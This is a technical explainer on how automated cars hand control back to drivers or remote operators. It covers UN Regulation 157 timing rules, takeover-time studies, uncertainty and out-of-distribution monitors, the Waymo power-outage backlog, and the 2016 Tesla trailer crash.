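The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed timing rules. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a Level 3 car at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The rules below come from its 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), a later supplement dealt with lane changes and terminology.

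The distances in this table assume that the car holds 130 km/h until the minimal risk manoeuvre starts.

| Seconds after the request | What happens if the driver does nothing | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A visual warning appears, with a sound, a vibration or both, and the car's own screens stop showing films or games | 0 m |
| 4 at the latest | The warning intensifies and includes a signal the driver can feel | 144 m |
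| 10 at the earliest | The minimal risk manoeuvre starts and the hazard lights come on | 361 m |
| About 19 | The car is stationary, having braked at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

A driver who does respond first has to look up. The screen shutdown helps, but it has no effect on a phone or a book. The driver then takes hold of the wheel, but the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it ends automated driving, for example by checking that they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. A driver can also take over by steering against the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Once the driver has control, the car may withdraw its steering support gradually, but it may not switch by itself to another function that keeps driving.

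Drivers regain control of the vehicle before they regain their understanding of the traffic. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that people in a driving simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation ended. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds may therefore still be driving badly half a minute later, even though the system has already recorded a successful takeover.

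If nobody responds, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest place it can reach. After a severe failure it may begin this manoeuvre at once, without waiting the ten seconds. Cars that drive themselves above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a hard shoulder, but they normally wait at least three seconds before starting the lane change. Braking should not exceed 4 m/s² except very briefly or after a severe failure. The system then turns itself off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the car.

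### What triggers a request

The United Nations regulation separates planned events, which are known in advance, from unplanned ones. For a planned event, such as the end of a motorway, the system has to issue the takeover request early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres ahead. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, the system has to issue the request when it detects the event.

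The system must also issue an immediate request if a failure stops it from meeting the regulation, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Pressing the brake or accelerator, or switching on the indicator, can also trigger a request.

None of these triggers is a threshold on a classifier's confidence. The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to return control, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation in which it will do so. A manufacturer could therefore declare persistently low confidence as such a situation, but would have to show that the request leaves enough time for a safe takeover.

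### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*. Takeover time averaged about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly when they were holding a device. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, so anything that delays the typical driver delays the slowest drivers more.

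In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to resume control on a simulated motorway when nothing urgent was happening. With no other task, the median response time was about 4.6 seconds and the slowest was almost 26 seconds. For people who were reading, the median was about 6.1 seconds and the slowest was 21 seconds. These drivers were under no time pressure, so the longest times don't show how they would react to a hazard, but they show how slowly drivers can respond when they can't see a reason for the request. This is usually the case when low classifier confidence triggers it.

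The average takeover time is a poor basis for a time limit. If 90 drivers in 100 take over in 4 seconds and the other ten need 24, the average is 6 seconds, but one driver in ten would still miss a 10-second limit. The minimal risk manoeuvre has to work for those drivers, in the conditions that caused the takeover request.

Most takeover studies use simulators, and the participants know they will probably get a takeover request within the hour. The owner of a Level 3 car may go weeks without one.

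### Why an object already in view leaves too little time

At 130 km/h a car travels 36 metres a second, so it covers a lidar range of 100 metres in 2.8 seconds. If a camera detects something on the road 200 metres ahead, the car reaches it in 5.5 seconds. Stopping at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay takes 148 metres, so the car can wait 1.4 seconds for a driver to take over before it has to brake. That is about half the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review.

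Regulation 157 requires the system to handle such cases itself, by performing an emergency manoeuvre when there is an imminent collision risk. It defines the risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the collision. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the system may delay switching off until the risk has passed. It may also issue a takeover request during the manoeuvre, but it must still drive for the next few seconds.

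The car may also slow down while it waits for the driver, provided it doesn't stop without a reason. If it decelerates at 2 m/s² for the ten seconds after the request, its speed drops from 130 to 58 km/h. It then needs another 32 metres to stop at 4 m/s², for a total of 294 metres, compared with 524 if it had held its speed for those ten seconds. A driver who takes over at that point has more time to understand the scene, because the car is travelling at less than half its original speed. The traffic behind has to react to the slowing car, but 2 m/s² is gentle braking.

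### Slow causes and sudden ones

A takeover request suits a loss of confidence that the software can extrapolate. Take a car in thickening rain whose average confidence for vehicles at a fixed distance is normally 0.95, and suppose that its developers don't want it to continue below 0.80. If the software waits until 0.80 to issue a request, the car spends the whole takeover below its limit. The request has to come at

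$$\theta = L + r\,(t_w + t_s)$$

where $L$ is the lower limit, $r$ the rate at which the average confidence is falling, $t_w$ the time allowed for the driver and $t_s$ the time needed to stop. At 130 km/h, $t_w + t_s$ is about 19 seconds. If confidence falls by 0.01 every ten seconds, the request has to come at 0.82. A more cautious setting of 0.85 would leave 50 seconds, or 1.8 kilometres of road.

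When the car enters a fog bank and confidence falls by 0.01 every second, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.99. The car's confidence is lower than that even in good weather, so no usable threshold is early enough, and the car has to slow down before involving the driver. The formula is accurate only if confidence falls at a constant rate, which it rarely does in real weather. Developers can still apply it to recorded drives to sort causes by how quickly they lower confidence, before deciding which ones justify a takeover request.

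Averaging confidence over a minute of driving also removes most of the uncertainty about single objects that the car should handle without a driver. A half-hidden motorcycle may lower one score for a second, but it hardly affects the average, and the car can respond by slowing down. Regulation 157 classes both bad weather and a falling load as unplanned events, and requires the car to issue a takeover request when it detects either. The request may be enough in bad weather, but when a load falls, the car has to brake or swerve before the driver takes over.

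### How early uncertainty predicts a failure

Several research groups have tested whether a network's uncertainty rises before a vehicle fails. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, used uncertainty to predict simulated crashes up to five seconds in advance. A follow-up by Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) combined several uncertainty measures into a trigger for collision avoidance, again in a simulator. The five-second warning is a best case, and a takeover depends on how often warnings come that early and how many false alarms there are.

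Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) measured both in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They used a small network that turns camera images directly into steering angles and drives round a simulated track at about 48 km/h. Because the network outputs an angle instead of a class, it has no softmax confidence. They instead measured uncertainty as the spread of steering angles across the members of a deep ensemble or across repeated dropout passes. They recorded this spread in normal sunny driving and set the alarm threshold so that only a chosen small share of normal driving would exceed it.

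They then tested the monitors on existing recordings of simulated drives, in which the car left the track 265 times. Some of these failures happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and others happened because a deliberately flawed version of the network was driving. The table gives averages over three groups of tests. SelfOracle, an older monitor, measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, without using the driving network.

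| Monitor | Caught 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead | Alarms that were right at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |

Three seconds is enough time for this car to stop, since braking from 48 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 2.7 seconds and 18 metres. The median driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed more than three seconds to take control, even with no other task, so three seconds is too short for a handover. The results therefore support using uncertainty to slow the car automatically, but offer little support for using it to alert a driver to take over.

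Results also varied widely around these averages. In moderately bad weather, the five-network ensemble caught every failure one second ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead. In severe weather it caught every failure three seconds ahead, but only 43% of its alarms were right, compared with 70% of SelfOracle's. Grewal and colleagues write that ensembles detected most failures without false alarms, which is true of the 50-network ensemble in most tests but not of the smaller ensembles they recommend for use in cars.

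Those shares would be much lower on a real road, where failures are rarer than in the tests. The researchers set the five-network ensemble's threshold to allow false alarms in 0.1% of normal driving windows. With one-second windows, that is 3.6 false alarms an hour. A car that would otherwise leave the road once in 100 hours would produce 360 false alarms for each correct one. It might be tolerable for the car to ease off automatically that often, but if each alarm were a takeover request, the driver could hardly start reading before being interrupted.

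The five-network ensemble needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, with all the networks running at the same time. But each network takes up less than 5 megabytes, so this result is weak evidence of how fast an ensemble of the large detectors in a production car would run.

### What the simulator leaves out

Grewal and colleagues tested lane keeping on a simulated track. The car drove at a constant speed, and a failure meant leaving the track. They note that other simulators are better suited to towns and to static and moving obstacles, and they leave physical vehicles and systems with separate perception and planning to future work. Their results do not cover cases where a classifier labels a pedestrian as a post while the steering remains steady.

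Simulated weather is also easier to detect than real weather in one respect. Night and snow in a simulator differ sharply from the sunny training images, and in much the same way in every frame. On a real motorway, a car may pass through spray, a tunnel and low sun within a few minutes and usually copes with all of them, so a monitor should not raise an alarm just because conditions are unusual. The study leaves it unclear how well its test covers this case, because one passage describes counting false alarms in normal sunny driving and another describes measuring the share of correct alarms in abnormal conditions.

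Nobody took over in these tests either, so they did not measure the benefit of a handover. Even when the software predicts a failure three seconds ahead, that benefit depends on a driver who may be half asleep, may steer the wrong way, or may brake for a danger that isn't there. To measure it, researchers would have to connect a real uncertainty monitor to a vehicle with untrained drivers and compare the outcomes with those of a car that only slowed down.

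### The driver monitor has a confidence score too

Before the car relies on a driver, its software has to confirm that the driver can respond. A classifier uses data from cabin cameras and other sensors to label the driver as watching the road, typing or asleep. Its confidence score can be wrong in the same way as a pedestrian classifier's score.

In *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?*, Roitberg, Peng and colleagues (2022) used Drive&Act, a large collection of in-car recordings, to examine two video networks that researchers often use to recognise what drivers are doing, such as working on a laptop or reading a magazine. One network gave most clips a confidence above 0.9, although its accuracy was much lower. Temperature scaling made the scores far more realistic. Using an additional network to choose a temperature for each clip reduced the expected calibration error further,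 to about 5%, or about 2.5% for activities with enough training examples.

Confidence scores for rare driver activities remained unreliable even after correction. This is a problem for takeovers because a driver who has fainted or is reaching into the back seat is unable to take over, and such cases are rare in training data. Lighting and camera position also differ from car to car, and Roitberg and colleagues note that driver-observation networks seldom run in the conditions they were trained in.

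Regulation 157 requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the car's controls, have appeared in the last 30 seconds. If each sign wrongly indicates an available driver 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a system that checks exactly two signs is wrong 0.25% of the time. A system that checks four and accepts any two is wrong 1.4% of the time, so adding signs without raising the required number makes the check weaker. The errors may not be independent, because eye closure and blinking are usually measured by the same camera and sunglasses can disrupt both measurements.

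The time limits are also loose. A driver who loses consciousness just after showing both signs may count as available for another 30 seconds. A warning can then sound for 15 seconds before the takeover request, and the minimal risk manoeuvre starts at least ten seconds after that. The total is 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. This delay does no harm while the car is driving well, but it is serious if the car needs help during that time, because the software relies on a driver who can't respond.

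### Choosing between automated driving, a handover and a stop

The car's confidence in the driver belongs in the same calculation as its confidence in the road. If $p$ is the probability that the driver takes over safely in time, a handover has the expected harm

$$p\,H_M + (1-p)\,H_F$$

where $H_M$ is the harm when the takeover succeeds and $H_F$ the harm when it fails. The software can compare this with the expected harm of continuing in automated mode and of an emergency stop.

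In heavy rain that makes perception unreliable, continuing might have an expected harm of 30, and stopping on a narrow hard shoulder 10. If a successful takeover has a harm of 1 and a failed one 40, handing over is the best choice when the probability of success, $p$, is above 0.77. If the driver monitor reports 0.95, the software calculates an expected harm of about 3 and issues a takeover request. But if drivers with that score take over safely only 70% of the time, the true expected harm is 12.7, and the car should have stopped. Overconfidence about the driver makes the software underestimate the harm of a handover, just as overconfidence about an object makes it underestimate the harm of driving normally.

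The probability $p$ also has to be the probability of a takeover within a certain time. Even a monitor that recognises "reading a magazine" with perfect accuracy doesn't provide this probability. To estimate it, developers have to combine the recognised activity with the whole distribution of takeover times measured for people doing that activity.

*Maintaining Driver Attentiveness in Shared-Control Autonomous Driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021), a work-in-progress paper from the Safe-SCAD project, describes a control loop that monitors the driver's eye movements and heart rate along with the state of the car. A neural network estimates the driver's attentiveness, and a controller then chooses alerts and changes of speed. The researchers derive the controller by probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely each outcome is in a mathematical model of the car and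 driver. The approach tries to keep the driver attentive before a takeover request becomes necessary, which is more promising than detecting inattention when it is too late to correct. Its guarantees hold only as far as the model's probabilities match real drivers and the network's real error rate.

### Showing drivers the uncertainty, and asking them too often

A car can also display its uncertainty continuously to give the driver some warning before a takeover request. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) tested this in a simulator study, *Automation Transparency*. The display combined a stylised heartbeat with a number, and the participants performed a visual search task while the car drove. Those who saw the display looked at the road more when uncertainty was high, adjusted their trust better and took over more safely. But the display increased their workload and interfered with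 the search task.

A driver who has to keep checking a heartbeat display is partly supervising the system again. This is a drawback in a Level 3 car, because freedom to do something else is the main reason to buy one. The display also reproduces any error in the confidence score behind it. If the classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, the heartbeat stays calm, and a driver who has learned to trust it may look up less often than a driver without the display.

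Frequent false requests also weaken the driver's response. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied people who performed a task while alarms of varying reliability sounded, and most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be genuine. If drivers behaved like this, they would ignore two thirds of the requests from a system that is right a third of the time. A laboratory alarm is easier to ignore than a car that vibrates the seat and then stops, so the effect on Level 3 drivers is probably smaller. They may instead take the wheel to silence the warning without looking properly, or stop using the system.

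False requests also create a direct risk, because each one exposes the driver to the unsteady first half minute that Merat and colleagues observed, in a situation the car would have handled. A developer who sets the threshold for takeover requests should therefore count an unnecessary handover as a risk as well as an annoyance.

### Level 3 cars and the rules they meet

Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in 2021, for heavy traffic on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h. The regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023, but each manufacturer declares its own maximum based on its sensors' range, so a particular car's limit may be lower. In Great Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, last updated in May 2026, describes automated lane keeping as one of the first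 commercially available systems that let a driver safely hand over control.

China is preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will strengthen requirements for training and informing users to prevent misuse. They build on the global rules adopted in June 2026, which a UN official expects to enter into force in January 2027, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports.

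Those draft rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to Japan's representative in a session report included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) lists a proposal that would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it has approval under the new regulation, giving manufacturers two routes to approval. A confidence-based takeover trigger suits a safety case better than a pass-or-fail track test, because in a safety case the developer can present evidence about lead times and false requests.

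### When the person is at a remote desk

Level 4 vehicles have no driver to call on, but some can consult remote staff. The vehicle hands over a decision but can keep control of its steering and brakes while a person answers a question about the scene. It usually waits for the answer at a standstill or at low speed, so a delay of several seconds is acceptable, though it wouldn't be on a motorway. The risk is that many vehicles may need an answer at the same time.

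A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 tested this. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

Three days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its taxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes ask staff for confirmation before proceeding. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. Requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some answers came so late that the waiting taxis added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended service in the area, had its taxis pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

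The confirmation rule dated from the early days of the service, and Waymo reports that it had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of staff, so the 7,000 crossings can't be turned into a success rate. The account is also a company's description of its own failure, but it is useful evidence because Waymo attributes part of the trouble to a safeguard. The request for confirmation held up some taxis that were able to cross dark junctions.

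### How a queue immobilises a fleet

A small model shows why such a backlog grows so quickly. It has 500 taxis and ten remote staff, who each take 30 seconds per request, so the team can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each taxi asks for help once an hour, or 8.3 requests a minute in total. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of 2.9, so the team's capacity is four standard deviations above the average and looks more than sufficient.

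Now a power cut makes every taxi ask after ten minutes of driving. The taxis generate 50 requests a minute at first, and the queue grows until so many of them are waiting that the rest generate only 20. From then on, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{N}{\mu} - T$$

where $N$ is the number of taxis, $\mu$ the number of requests the team can answer per minute and $T$ the driving time between requests. This gives $500/20 - 10 = 15$ minutes, including the half minute for the answer itself. At any moment, 300 of the 500 taxis are standing still.

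By the same formula, the wait would fall from 15 minutes to 2.5 if the staff answered in 15 seconds instead of 30. If better software let the taxis drive 25 minutes between requests, the sustained backlog would disappear with no extra staff. The model leaves out the effect of stopped taxis on everyone else, and that effect makes things worse. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular vehicles first. It warned that this is hard if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent.

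Requests for help from different vehicles can't be assumed to be independent, and neither can errors in consecutive frames or in sensors that share a cause of error. A confidence threshold that produces one request an hour when tested on a single vehicle can look harmless, but a power cut can trigger requests from many vehicles at once. To test for this, developers have to replay the same disturbance for the whole fleet simultaneously, with a realistic number of remote operators.

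### Giving the vehicle more context, and a limit on waiting

Waymo's main technical remedy was to tell its vehicles about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit signals more decisively. In the fusion rule for parallel perception paths, this changes the prior. Suppose the camera is 200 times as likely to show a signal as unlit when the signal has lost power as when it is working. If one signal in 1,000 is normally without power, the probability that an apparently unlit signal has lost power is only 0.17, so the taxi has good reason to ask a remote operator. In a district where half the signals have lost power, the probability is 0.995, and the taxi can proceed as at a four-way stop.

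Telling vehicles about a power cut creates a risk. Some signals in the affected district still work, but low sun or a parked lorry may hide their light from the camera. A vehicle that has received the outage information will classify such a signal as dark with high confidence, and may enter the junction against a red light without consulting a driver or remote operator. The outage information therefore has to be local and current, and the vehicle still has to check that cross traffic is stopping.

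Remote requests also need a time limit, like the ten-second limit for drivers. If no answer arrives in time, the vehicle should take a default action, such as moving to the kerb if the way is clear. Where possible, it should choose where to wait before sending the request, because a taxi can wait through a 15-minute queue for an operator at the roadside, but in a junction it would block the vehicles behind it.

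## Why confidence can be wrong when it matters, and what else can be checked

A vehicle requests help from a driver or a remote operator only if its software detects a problem. When the classifier is wrong with high confidence, or the detector misses an object, the vehicle drives on without requesting help. These failures have different causes, so a check for one may not catch the other.

### Unfamiliar objects with high scores

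A classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between its classes, so it can be high even for inputs far from the training data. Suppose a simple classifier separates pedestrians from cars by width alone, and its logit for "car" exceeds its logit for "pedestrian" by $4(w - 1.2)$, where $w$ is the width in metres. A person 0.5 metres wide gets a confidence of 0.94 for "pedestrian", and a car 1.8 metres wide gets 0.92 for "car". A lorry trailer 12 metres long, standing across the road, has a width of 12 metres from the vehicle's viewpoint. The training data contained no trailers, yet the classifier labels it a car with a confidence that rounds to 1, because its width is further from the boundary than any real car's.

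Temperature scaling hardly helps. At $T = 3$, the gap between the trailer's logits falls from 43.2 to 14.4, which still gives a confidence above 0.999999. Confidence for the ordinary car drops from 0.92 to 0.69, so a threshold of 0.8 would now trigger a fallback for the car but not for the trailer.

The last layer of a deep network works in a similar way, but uses many learned features instead of width. If an unfamiliar object produces unusually large feature values, the gaps between the logits can grow, and the softmax turns them into high confidence. Other unfamiliar objects land near a boundary and get a low score, so the threshold catches them largely by chance. In Grimmett and colleagues' experiment, however, LogitBoost gave the unfamiliar road signs near-certain confidence scores.

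### Calibration that no longer fits the conditions

A classifier can give misleading confidence scores even to familiar objects when the mix of conditions changes. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads and then deployed in Boston's winter snow.

Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.9. Of these, 900 come from dry days and 92% of them are correct. The other 100 come from rainy days and only 72% are correct. The overall accuracy is 90%, so the score appears perfectly calibrated. In a city where half the driving is in rain, accuracy at the same score is 82%, so the error rate rises from 10% to 18%. The vehicle still reports 0.9, and the fallback triggers no more often than before.

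Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, measured how far a classifier's performance can fall on pictures unlike those it was trained on. They trained a classifier to label pictures from a simulated racing car as safe, meaning that the car was on the track, or unsafe. On ordinary pictures, it labelled 0.42% of the unsafe ones as safe. They then tested it on 500 pictures that another network had generated as forecasts of what the camera would see, with distortions that the training pictures lacked. It labelled 52.78% of the unsafe ones as safe, more than 100 times the rate that testing only on ordinary pictures would have found. These error rates don't show how many of the wrong labels had high confidence.

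### Deliberately altered signs

An attacker can also change an input deliberately. If they control the whole image, they need to alter each pixel only slightly, because the effects add up. Suppose a classifier calculates the gap between its logits for "stop sign" and the alternative by multiplying 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and adding the results. A gap of 3 gives "stop sign" a confidence of 0.95. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the gap, it falls by $10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 10$, to −7, and the wrong class has a confidence of 0.999. A shift of 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps between black and white, which a person would hardly notice. On a real road, an attacker is more likely to use paint or stickers, which change fewer pixels by a larger amount.

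Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) included altered signs in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Five detectors, all trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, each gave a probability that the sign was there. The researchers set any probability below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five values. They required the average to reach 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres, and to stay above 0.75 from then on.

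The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. The second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and more obstructions, and added signs with graffiti, stickers or changed colours.

In one scenario, the weather was clear and bright, but the sign's contrast, texture and colour differed from normal. The average probability was about 0.65 until the car was 35 metres away, then fell to 0.15 at 32 metres. It was 0.40 at the stopping distance, rose to 0.70, dropped back to 0.42 at 17 metres and stayed high only within the last 8 metres. At 32 metres, where the average was lowest, the five detectors also agreed more closely than before, so a fallback triggered by their disagreement would have been less likely to start there than a few metres earlier.

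### Confidence that falls again on the approach

In the baseline scenario, with good weather and a clear view, confidence rose steadily as the car got closer and the sign filled more of the image, as developers might expect. It did not rise steadily in rain or when the sign was partly obstructed.

| Scene | Average at 25.55 m | Closer to the sign | Lasting confidence above 0.75 from about |
|---|---|---|---|
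| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | 0 | Slow to rise | 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | Near 0 | 0.68 at 16.5 m, then 0.55 at 13.5 m | 12.5 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | Rises in sudden steps | 11 to 12 m |
| Extreme rain and fog at dusk, tree in front | 0.70 | Above 0.75 at 19.5 m, then well below | 8 m |
| Altered sign in fog | 0.02 | Slow to rise | 11 to 12 m |

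The rain results are worse than they look because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance in every scenario. Their formula gives 50.72 metres for a wet road at this speed, so in rain the detectors would have needed to recognise the sign about twice as far away as the test required. By the same formula, braking alone takes 37 metres on a wet road. If the detector became confident only 12.5 metres from the sign, the car would run past it even if it braked with no delay.

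The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign that a person partly hid. A human kept control while the five detectors processed the camera images. At 10 mph (16 km/h), the detectors' average probability passed 0.75 at 28 metres and stayed high for most of the approach. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At an average of 0.15, the five probabilities add up to 0.75. Each is either zero or at least 0.20, so at least two detectors must have reported no sign.

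Software that made a new decision on every frame might release the brakes during such a dip. A lower threshold for leaving a braking manoeuvre wouldn't prevent this, because 0.15 is below any sensible setting. But stop signs stay in place, so once the software has recognised one with high confidence, it can keep the sign in memory until the camera has a clear view of where it stood. This would have helped during the dip at 10 mph, but not on the rainy night, when the average had never reached the threshold before it fell.

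Vassilev and colleagues present these cases as examples and don't report how many of the 2,028 scenarios failed. They acknowledge that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, that its weather is simplified and that its cameras don't blur at speed. The detectors weren't trained specifically for driving, and a production system would probably do better.

### Objects that have no score

In a second run with the real car, at 25 mph (40 km/h), the average stayed at about zero from 39 metres to the stopping distance of 19 metres. It passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. Before that, all five detectors agreed there was no sign, so the spread between them was also almost zero, and the output was the same as it would have been on an empty road.

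No threshold on detections can catch this failure. Let $M$ be the number of objects that get no box, and $E(t)$ the number of wrong detections with confidence above the threshold $t$. The number of errors that trigger no fallback is

$$U(t) = M + E(t).$$

Raising $t$ reduces $E(t)$, but $M$ doesn't depend on $t$. If a detector draws boxes around 950 of 1,000 pedestrians, even a threshold of 1 triggers a fallback for at most those 950, and the vehicle would drive on towards the other 50. The remaining error rate and the calibration error both exclude these 50 people.

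Developers can lower the detector's own cut-off so that it keeps boxes with lower scores. An object that scores 0.15 then gets a box with a low confidence, and the fallback can respond to it. However, the detector also keeps many more false boxes, and an object that produces no response at any level still gets no box.

Confidence won't reveal every error, so the vehicle also has to check other information. A second sensor may detect an object that the classifier missed, unless the cause of the error affects both sensors. A map may show a stop sign at the junction, though Vassilev and colleagues point out that maps can be out of date and that temporary signs appear at roadworks and near school buses. The software can also work out which parts of the road its sensors can't see, such as the area behind a parked ambulance, and choose a speed that allows for something coming out of them.

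### The white trailer in the 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S struck a semitrailer crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. McAllister and colleagues, citing NHTSA, attribute the crash to perception software that confused the trailer's white side with bright sky.

According to NHTSA, the car's data established that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake. The data also showed that the driver took no action to avoid the collision and had last raised the set speed, to 74 mph, less than two minutes before it. The day was clear and the road dry, which is compatible with a bright sky, but NHTSA does not list confusion between the trailer and the sky among the facts the data established.

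In the other official account, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention. ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation led to fatal Tesla crash* quotes the NTSB's finding that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing the Tesla's path". According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, the NTSB doesn't speculate about why the car failed to detect the trailer.

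McAllister and colleagues' interpretation of the crash is therefore possible, but these findings don't establish it, and they fit a missed object better than a wrong label. If the system could not identify crossing trucks, the software may not have detected the trailer at all. It would then have had no confidence score for the trailer, and passing probabilities to the planner would not have helped. The crash supports their argument only if the perception software gave the trailer some probability that later components did not use.

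No confidence value from the crash appears to be on the public record. The data NHTSA lists concern control modes, warnings and the driver's actions. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation define which data are needed to understand such crashes. As NHTSA (2018) quotes it, the recommendation concerns the vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of its control actions. Even with all of those data, investigators might still be unable to tell whether the classifier mislabelled an object with high confidence or the system failed to detect it.

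In a similar crash on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged struck another semitrailer and the Tesla's driver died, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

### Checking whether an input is familiar

An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input is from the training data, which the classifier's confidence does not measure. Suppose the cars used to train the width-only classifier average 1.8 metres wide, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The 12-metre trailer is then 51 standard deviations from the average car, so the detector flags it even though the classifier's confidence is almost 1. Developers can apply the same idea to the internal features of a deep network. They record the features of the training images, measure how far each new image's features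 are from them, and set the alarm threshold so that only a small share of familiar images triggers it.

The method relies on dangerous inputs looking unfamiliar in the features it measures. But a picture of a car pasted on a box may have much the same features as a real car, and a half-hidden pedestrian in drizzle may resemble thousands of training images. An unfamiliar input can also be harmless, such as a new style of advertising hoarding that the car can safely drive past.

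Most alarms from a detector of unfamiliar objects would be false, as with other monitors for rare failures. If one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar objects and 1% of familiar ones raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones for every 100,000 objects.

Mao and colleagues tried adapting the classifier to each unfamiliar image instead of raising an alarm. Their software makes several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages the classifier's predictions for them. It then adjusts the network's weights in one small step to make this average more decisive. On unfamiliar racing-car images, the share of unsafe images that the classifier labelled safe fell from 52.78% to 7.07%. In a second test, in which a cart balances a pole, this share fell only from 21.51% to 16.72%, and on ordinary images it rose from 0.53%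 to 1.34%.

This adaptation is risky when combined with a confidence threshold. It lowers the prediction's entropy whether or not the prediction is right, so the classifier can become more confident in a wrong label. Mao and colleagues measured the adapted classifiers' errors but not their calibration, so a developer would have to recheck the threshold with the adaptation running.

### Adjusting confidence to the weather and other conditions

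If accuracy at a given score depends on the weather, the software can adjust the score for the weather. In the calibration example, a score of 0.9 should become 0.92 on a dry day and 0.72 in rain. If the rain sensor gives an 80% probability of rain, the adjusted confidence is $0.8 \times 0.72 + 0.2 \times 0.92 = 0.76$. With a threshold of 0.8, the adjusted confidence would trigger a fallback, but the original score would not.

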